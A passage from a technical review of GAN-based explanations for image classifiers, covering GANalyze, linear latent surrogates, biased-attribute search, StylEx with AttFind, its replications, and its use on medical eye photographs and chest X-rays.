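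A more basic problem is that ranking can't find a direction that isn't already on the list. In the example, a single component happened to match the glasses. If the same cue were spread evenly over 100 components, each would change the logit by only 0.25 per standard deviation. All 100 would rank below hair length, even though moving one standard deviation along their combined direction would change the logit by 100 × 0.25/√100 = 2.5. Finding that combination requires using the classifier's output during the search.

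### Learning one direction that raises a score

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, learned such a direction for MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember a photograph. MemNet outputs a score rather than a class, but the method works with any differentiable output. Let s be the score and α the desired increase. The method looks for the direction θ that minimises

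E[(s(G(z + αθ)) − s(G(z)) − α)²]

where E is the average over random vectors z, image classes and values of α. Moving an image by αθ should thus change its score by exactly α. The researchers used BigGAN and held the class of each image fixed, so a cheeseburger could become a more memorable cheeseburger but not a face.

The loss can be related to the gradient that Latent Shift uses. Let h be the gradient of the score with respect to z. For small α, the score changes by about αhᵀθ, so the loss is proportional to the average of (hᵀθ − 1)². If the matrix E[hhᵀ] is invertible, the minimum is at

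θ = (E[hhᵀ])⁻¹E[h]

The average gradient E[h] determines what θ can contain. A cue that raises the score in half of the images and lowers it by the same amount in the other half contributes nothing to this average, however strongly it affects each image.

On test images, the MemNet score rose by 0.68 for every unit of α, where perfect control would have given 1. Goetschalckx and colleagues inspected the images and found that moving along this single direction changed several properties. As the score rose, the main object became larger, moved towards the centre, and became rounder or squarer. The images also became simpler, brighter, more colourful and redder, and dogs' eyes became more expressive.

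A memory experiment tested whether the edits also affected people. Online workers watched a stream of generated images and pressed a key whenever one reappeared. The odds that they recognised a repeated image slightly more than doubled between α = −0.2 and α = 0.2. This is strong evidence that the changes together make images more memorable, but it doesn't separate their effects. *Memorability* (2021), a review of the field, cites the GANalyze images as showing that MemNet gives higher scores to larger objects. The images are consistent with that, but size, brightness and position all changed together. A firmer test would enlarge the object while holding the other features constant.

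### A linear stand-in for the classifier

GANalyze needs gradients from the scoring network. Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021), in *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, needed only its predictions. They trained a StyleGAN2 on medical images, generated a large set of synthetic images from random vectors w, and had the classifier label each one. Then they fitted a logistic regression that predicts these labels directly from w:

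f̃(w) = σ(aᵀw + b)

Here σ converts a number into a probability, and the vector a holds one coefficient per latent dimension. Moving w along a changes the predicted probability the most per unit of distance. To explain a real image, they used an encoder to find its w, added multiples of a to it, and generated the altered images.

In the three-direction example, a linear fit to the logit would recover the cue that PCA discarded. Each coefficient is the direction's logit effect divided by its standard deviation, which gives 0.1/√10 = 0.03 for head rotation, 0.3/√4 = 0.15 for hair length and 2.5/√0.1 = 7.9 for glasses. The vector a would therefore point almost exactly along the glasses direction. The same fit would also recover a cue spread over 100 components.

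Schutte and colleagues first explained a classifier that grades knee osteoarthritis, using 20,123 X-rays. As the predicted severity increased, the altered images showed a narrower joint space and growing bony spurs (osteophytes). The sequence resembled the same patient's real X-rays taken 12, 24 and 72 months later. Three radiologists could tell synthetic X-rays from real ones only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

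These results show that the generator produces realistic knees and that the direction follows a plausible course of the disease. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the classifier learned clinically relevant features. Joint narrowing and bony spurs tend to develop together, so a generator may draw both even when the classifier uses only one of them.

The linear function also only approximates the classifier. For knees, the classifier had an AUC of 89% and the function 80%. For a second classifier, which detects tumour cells in patches of lymph-node tissue, the figures were 92% and 95%. Schutte and colleagues do not specify whether the function's AUC measures agreement with the classifier or with the medical labels. If it measures agreement with the labels, the 95% shows that the function predicts tumours well, but not that it copies the classifier. Comparing the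 function's predictions with the classifier's on the same images would show whether it does. The encoder and generator also could not redraw the tissue images accurately, perhaps because the GAN rarely produces patterns that are uncommon in its training data.

### Searching for a bias nobody has named

A direction that raises a classifier's score often changes the attribute the classifier is meant to predict. For a gender classifier, it tends to make faces more masculine or more feminine. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, searched for other attributes that alter the prediction when changed, such as head pose for a gender classifier. They call these biased attributes.

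Li and Xu represent an attribute, such as a dark background, by a hyperplane, a flat boundary in the latent space that separates images with the attribute from images without it. The hyperplane consists of all z for which wᵀz + o = 0. The offset o fixes its position, and the normal vector w, which is perpendicular to it, serves as the latent direction.

For each random z, the method first moves z onto the hyperplane. It then takes N evenly spaced steps along the normal, generates an image at each one, and has the classifier score it. With pᵢ as the predicted probability for the ith image, the total variation loss is

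L_V = −log [ (1/(N − 1)) Σ |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ| ]

The sum adds the sizes of all the rises and falls in the prediction. If the probability climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over six images, the average change per step is 0.6/5 = 0.12. Minimising the loss maximises this average. Because the sum ignores the direction of each change, the search can find a cue that raises the score in some images and lowers it in others. In GANalyze, these opposite effects would cancel out in the average.

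On its own, this loss has an easy solution, namely the target attribute itself. Li and Xu therefore added an orthogonalisation penalty, which should keep the new normal w_b at right angles to the target's normal w_t and to the normals w_k of any biases the user already knows about:

L_⊥ = w_bᵀw_t + Σ_k w_bᵀw_k

The full loss is L_V + λL_⊥, with λ set to 10 or 100. As printed, the penalty L_⊥ does not do what Li and Xu intend, because an inner product is zero at right angles but negative when two vectors point in opposite directions. If w_t = (1, 0), a normal w_b of (0, 1) has a penalty of 0, while (−1, 0) has a lower penalty of −1, even though it is the target attribute in reverse. The total variation loss L_V does not prevent this, because reversing the order of the images leaves every |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ| unchanged. Making the reversed w_b longer would even reduce the penalty without limit.

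A squared or absolute inner product between unit vectors would be smallest when they are at right angles, as intended. The experiments suggest that the software used something like this. On faces, the cosine between the discovered and target normals was only about 0.002 in absolute value, whereas minimising the printed formula would have pushed that value towards 1.

### How guided search compared with ranked directions

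Li and Xu directly compared guided search with ranking. Their main baseline was the Hessian Penalty, an unsupervised method that searches for directions whose effects on the image don't interact. They removed the direction closest to the target attribute, ranked the others by total variation, and kept the one that changed the classifier's output most.

Li and Xu first tested classifiers whose bias they knew. They trained these classifiers on skewed selections from two simple datasets, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and dSprites (geometric shapes), so that a chosen attribute matched the target 90% of the time. The generators were decoders of variational autoencoders, not GANs. The second experiment used StyleGAN and two gender classifiers, trained on the face datasets CelebA and FFHQ. The true bias of these classifiers was unknown, so Li and Xu substituted whichever of age, smile, glasses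 and pose changed the classifier's output most when varied along an existing direction.

The table gives average absolute cosines, which are 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A good result has a high value for the biased attribute and a low value for the target. The last column gives the expected average for a random direction, which follows from the number of latent dimensions (10 in the first experiment and 512 in the second).

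| Classifier's training data | Hessian Penalty: biased attribute | Hessian Penalty: target | Li and Xu: biased attribute | Li and Xu: target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| dSprites | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| FFHQ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Li and Xu judge the methods mainly by the difference between the two cosines, and their method leads on that measure on all four datasets. In the first experiment, however, their method's directions were on average no closer to the biased attribute than random directions would be, so its whole advantage came from avoiding the target. On faces, the two FFHQ results were 0.28 and 0.06, which average 0.17, and the two CelebA results were 0.05 and 0.07, so only the 0.28 is clearly better than chance.

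On faces, the directions found by guided search changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.11 per step for both classifiers, compared with 0.02 and 0.05 for the ranked baseline. Over the five steps in each six-image sequence, this adds up to about 0.55 for guided search and 0.10 to 0.25 for the baseline. So guided search found directions that affect the classifiers much more, even though they mostly did not match the attribute chosen as the correct answer.

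This is probably because the discovered directions mix several attributes. On SmallNORB, they changed the probability by 0.13 per step, while the known biased attribute on its own changed it by only 0.06. Li and Xu explain the excess by traces of the target attribute. Any other attribute that affects the classifier could also add to the change, and the loss rewards including as many of them as possible.

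The example images from the face experiment seem more convincing than the cosines. For the FFHQ classifier, guided search produced a sequence in which the head turned, while the baseline changed the person's gender. When Li and Xu listed age, glasses, pose and smile as known biases, the search found directions for lighting and for baldness or hair length. The lighting direction also changed the beard in some faces.

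The third experiment applied the method to classifiers of cats, towers, conference rooms and bedrooms. Each generator produced only one category, so the target could not change and the penalty was unnecessary. The search found directions for the shade of a cat's fur, a tower's resemblance to the Eiffel Tower, the layout of a conference room and the number of beds in a bedroom.

No correct answers exist for these, so Li and Xu asked ten people to name what changed in each sequence, without telling them which method had produced it. Each of the four attributes was the most common answer for its category. For the baseline's sequences, people gave scattered answers or none. This shows that people could interpret the new directions, but not that the classifiers respond to the attributes they named. Participants who saw several changes were told to name only the most salient one, which may not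 be the one that moved the prediction.

### Directions chosen in advance

One way to avoid unreadable mixtures is to decide beforehand which attributes the search may use. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the user type in these attributes. The method uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to turn each phrase into an edit direction for the generator. Each direction has a weight that sets how much of the attribute to add or remove. An optimiser adjusts all the weights together until the edited image misleads the classifier under study.

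The output includes the counterfactual images and histograms of how sensitive the classifier is to each attribute. The user needs no labelled test set, and the method also works for networks that locate points on a face. Every direction has a name from the start, so the user doesn't have to guess what a sequence of images shows.

However, the search covers only what the user thought to type, so someone who never considers chest tubes will not find that a classifier depends on them. The direction's name may also be inaccurate. If CLIP associates "elderly" with glasses, the direction for age may add glasses, and the histogram will show their effect as an effect of age.

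*Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (2022) restricts the search with measurements instead of words. The measurements come from existing face-analysis networks, which outline regions such as hair and skin or locate landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. The method uses them to find directions that change one thing, such as face shape or skin colour, and then builds counterfactual images from these directions to explain a classifier. This should reduce the mixing, but only for subjects that already have such networks, and few types of medical image have anything as detailed.

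Researchers can also check readable and guided directions against each other. If the best readable direction changes the logit by 0.3 and a guided one of similar length changes it by 2.5, the readable set is missing something the classifier uses. Li and Xu's face results show a similar gap. The size of the effect alone doesn't identify the cue, so the next step would be to examine the guided direction and vary its visible changes one at a time.

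A guided search that barely changes the classifier's output is harder to interpret. The classifier may not respond to anything the generator can change, or the generator may never produce the cue the classifier uses, as in the retinal test in *Explaining in Style*.

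## Training the generator together with the classifier in StylEx

A search through a trained GAN can find only the cues that the GAN can generate. StylEx, the method that *Explaining in Style* introduced in 2021, therefore trains a new StyleGAN2 generator for each classifier and penalises the generator when the classifier scores a reconstructed image differently from the original. After training, a procedure called AttFind searches for the generator's style coordinates that change the classifier's output most.

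StylEx is also meant to show one attribute at a time. According to the StylEx paper, GANalyze produced a possible counterfactual image for a classifier that separates lions from cheetahs, but changed all the relevant attributes together. With StylEx, a user should be able to see how larger pupils change a cat's score while its ears, mouth and fur stay the same.

### How the classifier's output enters the generator

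The classifier C already exists, and its weights stay fixed. Three other networks train together: an encoder E, the generator G and a discriminator D. Each training image x goes through five steps:

1. The classifier scores x. Its output C(x) has one number per class.
2. The encoder maps x to a latent vector w = E(x). In an ordinary StyleGAN2, w comes from a random vector instead.
3. The method appends C(x) to w. With 512 latent dimensions and two classes, the result has 514 entries.
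4. Affine transformations turn these entries into style coordinates, from which the generator draws the reconstruction x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
5. The discriminator, the encoder and the classifier each process x′, and their outputs enter the training loss.

Because of step 3, each style coordinate has the form

sᵢ = aᵢᵀE(x) + bᵢᵀC(x) + cᵢ

where training sets the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ and the offset cᵢ. The middle term lets a coordinate depend directly on the classifier's output. According to the StylEx researchers, this helps StyleSpace to contain more attributes that affect the decision. It doesn't oblige the generator to draw them, however. Training could set every bᵢ to zero and so ignore the classifier's output, which is why StylEx also has a loss term that depends on the classifier.

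### What each loss term prevents

The generator and encoder minimise a sum of four losses:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The adversarial loss L_adv is the usual contest with the discriminator. It prevents blurry or otherwise unrealistic images.

The path regularisation L_reg comes from StyleGAN2. It penalises the average of (‖Jᵀy‖ − a)², where J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to w, y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average of the lengths ‖Jᵀy‖. This helps keep the effect of a step in w similar in size across latent space. It also counteracts the kind of imbalance between latent directions that made the heart in the Latent Shift example change 900 times as much as the faint line. But the penalty applies to steps in w, whereas AttFind changes individual style coordinates, whose effects can still differ greatly in size.

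The reconstruction loss has three parts:

L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁

- The first part adds up the absolute pixel differences. The discriminator would accept any realistic face, so without this term the generator could return a different person.
- LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the two images by their activations in a pretrained image network. If sharp strands of hair land one pixel away from their true position, the pixel term may penalise them more than a smooth brown patch. LPIPS makes the smooth patch costly because its texture is wrong.
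- The last part compares the latent vectors of the original and the reconstruction. If the generator ignored some entry of w, the encoder could not recover that entry from the redrawn image, so this term discourages the generator from wasting information.

A generator could do well on all of these terms and still leave out what the classifier looks at. A lesion of 20 pixels covers 0.03% of an image of 256 by 256 pixels, so omitting it adds very little to the reconstruction loss. The classifier loss makes the omission expensive:

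L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With two classes, if the classifier gives "sick" a probability of q on the original and p on the reconstruction, the divergence is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). If q is 0.9, a reconstruction with p = 0.8 has a divergence of 0.04, while one without the lesion and with p = 0.1 has a divergence of 1.76. The gradient of the divergence passes back through the fixed classifier to the generator, which learns to restore the lesion.

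The classifier loss therefore pushes the reconstruction gap towards zero. It also discourages the generator from producing images of only one class, since a generator that reconstructed every retina as healthy would incur a higher loss on each diseased one. But the loss depends only on the classifier's output, so the generator could also lower it by adding marks that affect the classifier but are invisible to people.

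No term in the StylEx training loss encourages each style coordinate to control a single attribute. StylEx relies on StyleGAN2 for this, because Wu and colleagues had found StyleGAN2's style coordinates to be well disentangled after ordinary training. The user studies address whether the coordinates remain disentangled after training with an encoder and a classifier.

The formula also does not show the weights of the terms. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, tried to replicate the method and corresponded with one of its inventors. They list a weight of 1 for the pixel term and 0.1 each for LPIPS and the latent comparison.

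### How AttFind chooses coordinates

AttFind runs separately for each target class y. For the class "cat", it starts from a set of images that the classifier does not label as cats, and looks for changes that raise their cat score. The user sets a threshold t and a maximum number M of coordinates. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of coordinates.
2. For each remaining image and each style coordinate not yet on the list, generate one version of the image with the coordinate raised and one with it lowered. Record how much each version changes the score for y.
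3. For each coordinate and each direction, average these effects over the remaining images.
4. If raising a coordinate and lowering it both increase the average score, set both averages to zero.
5. Add the coordinate with the largest average effect to the list, together with its direction.
6. Remove every image whose score this change raised by more than t. AttFind treats these images as explained.
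7. Return to step 2, and stop when no images remain or the list has M coordinates.

The pseudocode in *Explaining in Style* doesn't match the text on the last step. The loop continues while the list has fewer than M coordinates *or* any images remain, so it could average over an empty set of images. Replacing "or" with "and" gives the rule in the text.

A small invented example shows why the procedure removes images. Let t = 1, and suppose that raising three coordinates has these effects on the target score, while lowering them reduces it:

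| Coordinate | Image A | Image B | Image C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| s2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| s3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

AttFind first picks s1, which has the highest average effect. Changing s1 raises the scores of A and B by more than 1, so both images leave the set. Only C remains. On C, s2 has an effect of 1.5 and s3 has none, so AttFind picks s2, which leaves no images in the set.

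Ranking by average effect would put s3 second. But s3 affects the same two images as s1 and may well encode the same attribute, such as glasses. A user who saw only s1 and s3 would have no explanation for C.

The choice depends on the threshold. With t = 1.85, the first round removes only A. The averages over B and C are then 0.8 for s2 and 0.85 for s3, so s3 comes second. With a threshold above 2, AttFind never removes an image and simply ranks by average.

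Another coordinate in the example, s4, raises the scores by 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4 when increased, and by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 when decreased. Its average of 1.5 is the highest of any coordinate, but step 4 discards it because decreasing it also raises the scores, by 0.3 on average. This is sensible if s4 simply damages the picture. All the images start with a low score for the target class, so almost any damage that confuses the classifier could raise it. The user also couldn't describe the effect of such a coordinate with a clear statement like "larger pupils raise the score".

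The same rule can remove a real cue that works in opposite directions in different images. Suppose raising a coordinate changes the score by +2 on one image and −1 on another, while lowering it changes the scores by −1 and +2, respectively. Both averages are +0.5, so AttFind discards the coordinate, although each image has a direction that raises its score by 2. GANalyze has a similar limitation.

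The effects in step 2 are changes in logits. The same change in logit alters a probability less when the probability is near 0% or 100%. An increase of 2 takes one image from 27% to 73% but another only from 1% to 7%, and AttFind treats both effects as equally large. If the classifier has a separate logit for each class, the probabilities depend on the differences between logits. A change that raises the logits for cat and dog by 2 each would therefore rank high in AttFind but leave both probabilities unchanged.

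Every effect compares the original reconstruction with a version that differs in one coordinate, so the effects stay the same from round to round and a program needs to compute them only once. This takes 2KN runs of the generator and the classifier for N images and K coordinates, or half a million runs for 250 images and 1,000 coordinates.

AttFind also works with more than two classes. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the top attributes AttFind found for Brewer's blackbird matched attributes in the dataset's taxonomy.

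### Explaining a single image

AttFind's list describes the classifier's behaviour over many images. StylEx offers two ways of choosing from the list to explain the classifier's decision on one image.

Independent selection changes each listed attribute of a given photograph separately, measures the effect on the classifier's output, and shows the k altered images with the largest effects. The StylEx paper uses it to explain why an age classifier labelled one person as old. Five attributes each had a considerable effect, and they differed from those with the largest average effect over the whole dataset.

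van de Geijn and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on one face and named the five strongest attributes "add glasses", "white hair", "neck coverage", "receding hairline" and "shiny white hair". Two of the five concern white hair. Independent selection doesn't check for such overlap, so a list of five attributes may contain fewer than five separate reasons.

Subset selection finds several attributes that flip the decision together. It starts with the attribute change that has the largest effect, then repeatedly adds the one that increases the effect most, until the predicted class changes. With ten attributes, this takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 trial images, whereas testing every combination would take 1,023. For one leaf that the classifier labelled as sick, three attributes had small effects on their own but flipped the decision together.

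This greedy search can miss combinations. If two attributes affect the score only when both change, neither stands out at the start, and the search may never try them together. The set of changes it finds is enough to flip the decision, but a smaller set may exist.

The StylEx paper notes that an edit that flips the classifier's prediction does not necessarily change the true label. A leaf edited until the classifier labels it healthy may have lost only what the classifier associates with disease, which could be a bias from the training set. The edited images are therefore useful for finding biases, but they cannot serve on their own as evidence about leaves.

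### Flip rates with and without classifier training

To measure the attributes' effect, the researchers changed up to ten of them at once on 1,000 randomly chosen images and counted how many predictions flipped. All the classifiers used the MobileNet architecture and had an accuracy of at least 95%.

"Explaining in Style" compared StylEx with two alternatives. Both used a standard StyleGAN2, trained without the appended classifier output or the classifier loss. One chose the coordinates with AttFind, and the other used a method that Wu and colleagues had developed to find the coordinates for a known attribute, such as grey hair, from example images.

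That method takes images that show the attribute and examines one style coordinate at a time. For each image, it subtracts the coordinate's average over generated images in general and divides by its standard deviation. This gives a normalised difference δ. The coordinate's relevance is

θ = |mean of δ| / standard deviation of δ

with both taken over the example images. A coordinate that is always about 2 units above average, with a spread of 0.5, gets a relevance of 4. One that is 3 units above average but has a spread of 3 gets only 1. Of the 26 attributes that Wu and colleagues tested this way, 16 had a single controlling coordinate, while youth was entangled with other attributes.

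The method identifies which coordinates correlate with a label, whereas AttFind changes a coordinate and measures the classifier's response. For example, if a coordinate for grass is consistently high in photographs of dogs, it would have a high relevance for "dog" even if the classifier ignored the background. In AttFind, changing that coordinate would have no effect on the classifier's output.

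The flip rates were as follows.

| Classifier | StylEx | Standard StyleGAN2, AttFind | Standard StyleGAN2, selection of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas with and without diabetic macular oedema | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
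| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |

On faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from AttFind. Training the generator together with the classifier adds 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images (about 1.2 points for a rate of 83%). A standard face generator evidently already produces enough of the features these classifiers use, such as glasses. Anyone explaining a similar face classifier could probably use an existing StyleGAN2 instead of training a new one.

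Retinas are the opposite case, because no choice of coordinates could have helped the standard generator, which had collapsed to healthy images. Leaves and wild cats lie in between, with gains of 33 and 48 points. The StylEx researchers attribute the gains on retinas and leaves to the subtle features, covering small areas, that separate the classes.

However, the comparison removed the appended output and the classifier loss together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The loss is the more likely cause of the improvement on retinas, because it directly penalises redrawing a sick retina as a healthy one.

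Cats and dogs have the lowest rate, 25%. The researchers attribute this to the large visual differences between the two animals, and found that changing 40 attributes flipped the classification of 94% of the images. The classifier apparently combines many cues, so the top ten attributes are usually not enough to explain a decision. A list of 40 changes is also too long to be the short, readable explanation that StylEx was meant to provide.

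The 100% result for retinal images is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same classifier was used to train the generator, choose the coordinates and run the final test.

### Whether people can tell the attributes apart

Two user studies in *Explaining in Style* tested whether the attributes are coherent, meaning that each looks the same on different images, and distinct from one another. In the first, participants saw four short animations. The two on the left showed one attribute changing, and participants had to pick which of the two on the right showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attributes tested were the top six coordinates from StylEx and from the baseline of Wu and colleagues.

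| Classifier | Baseline: correct answers | StylEx: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 98% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91% | 92% |
| Cats and dogs | 65% | 93% |

People could recognise the baseline's leaf attributes almost as well as those of StylEx, but changing ten of the baseline's attributes flipped only 14.6% of the predictions. This test therefore has to be read together with the flip rates, since people can easily recognise attributes that are mostly irrelevant to the classifier.

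An entangled attribute can also pass the test. If a coordinate always adds glasses and wrinkles together, participants can match the animations easily, but their correct answers don't show which of the two changes affected the classifier's score.

In the second study, other participants saw the effect of changing a single coordinate on four images and described the most prominent change in one to four words. The study covered only faces, cats and dogs, because ordinary people know these well enough to describe them. All descriptions shared a word for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, but for fewer than half of the baseline's. For example, all participants used "glasses" for the top StylEx coordinate of the age classifier.

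This is good evidence that the main visible change is easy to name. But participants named only the most prominent change, so their agreement can't rule out smaller changes that accompany it. Neither study included retinal images, where training the generator with the classifier mattered most.

### Two attempts at replication

Two groups tried to replicate StylEx in 2022. Both had to write their own training code in PyTorch, a neural network library, because the original was not public.

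van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on three datasets, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels from the 256 by 256 used in the original work. Their user study had 54 participants. They concluded that people could identify the attributes "to a certain degree", that the attributes were distinct, and that changing them was sufficient to flip predictions. They warned that their results are not directly comparable with the originals because of the lower resolution and poorer image quality.

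van der Vleuten and colleagues added a measurement of image quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through a pretrained network and compares the averages and the spread of the resulting features. A higher value means that the generated images differ more from real ones. The FID rose with the number of attributes changed in each counterfactual image.

This casts some doubt on the 94% flip rate for cats and dogs, since an image with 40 altered attributes may no longer look like a real animal. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the FID compares whole collections of images and would also rise if every edited face were realistic but too many wore glasses. The effect may also have been larger in the replication's weaker models than in the originals.

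van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the architecture and loaded the weights of the only pretrained generator that the StylEx researchers had released, the one for perceived age. Running AttFind on 250 faces gave the same top four attributes as the original model: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and the change from dark to white hair. This confirms that the search works as described on that generator. It can't show whether a newly trained generator would yield the same list. For one face, the rebuilt model and the released software both gave a probability of 39%, while the original paper had printed 17%.

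They also repeated both user studies, with 30 people in each. In the matching task, 94% of answers were correct for perceived gender and 98% for perceived age, close to the original results. The age animations came from the original researchers, so that part used new participants but not a new model.

In the description task, the figures from van de Geijn and colleagues show that most participants agreed on a word for all but two coordinates, although the researchers state that the one for skin colour was the only exception. For one face coordinate, only 30% used the most common word, "tooth". For the skin-colour coordinate, 37% wrote "bright", 30% "skin" and 27% "light". The disagreement over skin colour matters because skin pigmentation is also first on the attribute list for the age classifier. If people can't tell whether the skin or the lighting has changed, they can't tell which one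 the classifier responds to.

Training was the hardest part of StylEx to replicate. The original researchers told van de Geijn and colleagues that it had taken about a week on eight graphics processors. The replication used 32-by-32-pixel images of handwritten eights and nines, and training took nine hours on one processor. Even then, the reconstruction loss often stalled, and some runs never recovered. The published digit reconstructions came from a model trained with a faulty classifier that labelled every digit as an eight, which in effect meant training without a classifier. The replication therefore could not test StylEx's central claim that training the generator with the classifier improves the explanations.

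StylEx also makes classifiers harder to compare because each one needs its own generator, whereas two classifiers can share one decoder in Latent Shift. Two age classifiers might yield different attribute lists because they use different cues, or because two unstable training runs arranged the style coordinates differently. Training several generators for the same classifier would show how much the lists vary by chance, but each generator takes about a week to train on eight processors.

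## What StylEx found in eye photographs and chest X-rays

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers in a June 2023 preprint, which *eBioMedicine* published in April 2024. They asked a panel of experts what the attributes were and why each might predict the label.

The workflow has four stages: train a classifier, train a StylEx generator with it, search for the style coordinates that affect the classifier most, and show animations of those coordinates to the panel. The photographs of the front of the eye came from a screening programme for diabetic patients in Los Angeles. The retinal photographs came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and the chest X-rays came from hospitals in India and the United States.

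The table lists the 15 attributes the panel reviewed. A plus sign means that more of the attribute raised the prediction, and a minus sign means that more of it lowered the prediction. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Attributes that passed the automatic filter | Attributes the panel reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | Spokes in the lens (+), dimmer red reflex (+) |
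| Front of the eye | HbA1c of 9% or more | 0.70 | 3 | Paler eyelid margin (+), thicker corneal arcus (−) |
| Front of the eye | Haemoglobin below 11 g/dL | 0.79 | 5 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye (+), heavier eyeliner (+) |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | 3 | Wider veins (+) |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | Narrower arteries (+) |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | 6 | More visible vessels behind the retina (+) |
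| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.97 | 8 | Enlarged left ventricle (+), wider centre of the chest or prominent aorta (+), darker image (+) |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | 9 | More conspicuous bones (+), larger upper lungs (−), higher collarbones (−) |

Lang and colleagues meant to explain only classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, so that there would be something meaningful to visualise, but four of the eight fall below that threshold, one of them only slightly. The HbA1c classifier ranks about three in ten pairs of patients in the wrong order. StylEx can still show what changes this classifier's score, but that score is a poor guide to blood sugar.

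### Changes to the search

A confounder is a factor, such as age, that is linked to both how an image looks and its label. To detect confounders, Lang and colleagues gave most of the classifiers extra outputs for the patient's sex and whether the patient was over 60. The generator's classifier loss covered all the outputs. They then ranked style coordinates by their effect on the main output alone and measured how the selected ones affected the sex and age outputs.

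Extra outputs can reveal only confounders that someone has listed in advance. The classifier for abnormal X-rays had no extra outputs, and no classifier had one for the patient's position during the X-ray, which the panel later suspected of causing two of the findings.

The generator had 5,952 style coordinates. The researchers discarded the first 2,048, from its two earliest layers, because these tended to produce coarse and unrealistic changes. Discarding them may also have removed real cues that affect the layout of the whole image. The researchers then raised and lowered each remaining coordinate by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, half from each class, and counted how often the prediction changed by more than 0.15.

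A coordinate passed if this happened in more than X% of the images in both classes, or more than 2X% of those in one class. Reversing the change also had to reverse the effect. The researchers set X by hand, usually near 10, so that about ten attributes remained for each classifier. The number that passed therefore doesn't show how many cues the classifier uses.

AttFind, the original search, averages changes in logits, whereas the new rule applies its 0.15 threshold to the prediction itself. If the prediction is a probability, an image at 50% needs a logit change of only 0.6 to cross the threshold, while an image at 2% needs 2.3, so the new rule favours attributes that affect borderline images. The new rule also doesn't remove images that have already been explained, so several coordinates for the same attribute can meet the threshold.

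### Who chose and interpreted the attributes

Forty-two attributes passed the filter, but the panel had time to discuss only 15. One expert for each kind of image chose them based on whether the change was clearly visible, whether it duplicated another attribute, and whether it looked physiologically plausible.

*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes the nine-member panel, which included clinicians, social scientists, a researcher who studies how people use medical devices, and the developers of the StylEx models. For each attribute, the members saw five animated images and the change in the prediction for each image. The clinicians and developers first agreed on a plain description of the visual change, such as "eyelid margins become paler". The social scientists then looked for supporting or conflicting evidence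 and raised questions about how hospitals had collected the data. Finally, the whole panel proposed explanations and agreed on a summary.

### Signs that doctors already know

Seven of the 15 attributes are known signs of the condition or of something closely related to it. For cataract, spokes of clouding spread from the edge of the lens towards its centre, and the red reflex, the orange glow of the retina in a photograph, dimmed. For abnormal X-rays, the left side of the heart grew, and the centre of the chest widened or the aorta became more prominent. As predicted haemoglobin fell, vessels on the white of the eye faded, which is a well-known sign of anaemia. Narrow retinal arteries are also a well-known sign of high blood pressure.

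The seventh is the widening of retinal veins in predicted smokers. Studies have reported this association, but the panel could not separate the effects of smoking from those of heart disease and diabetes, which often occur in the same people. The classifier may be responding to the effects of heart disease rather than smoking.

Lang and colleagues treat such rediscoveries as positive controls, which test whether the method finds what it should. The original StylEx work had already passed a similar test. It found haemorrhages and exudates (deposits of leaked fluid) in images of retinal disease, according to Wevolver's *Interactive StylEx system aims to unveil how a classifier operates*.

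### Eyeliner, exposure and collarbones

Eyeliner is the clearest likely confounder. Thicker and denser eyeliner raised the predictions of both low haemoglobin and female sex. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. Some members wondered whether the effect would appear with darker skin or with eyeliner in other colours.

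The extra output for sex supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Eyeliner might also indicate an age group in which anaemia is common, and the edit would still raise both predictions. The panel's suggestions included running the classifier on each sex separately. If eyeliner still raised the prediction among women, sex could not be the whole explanation.

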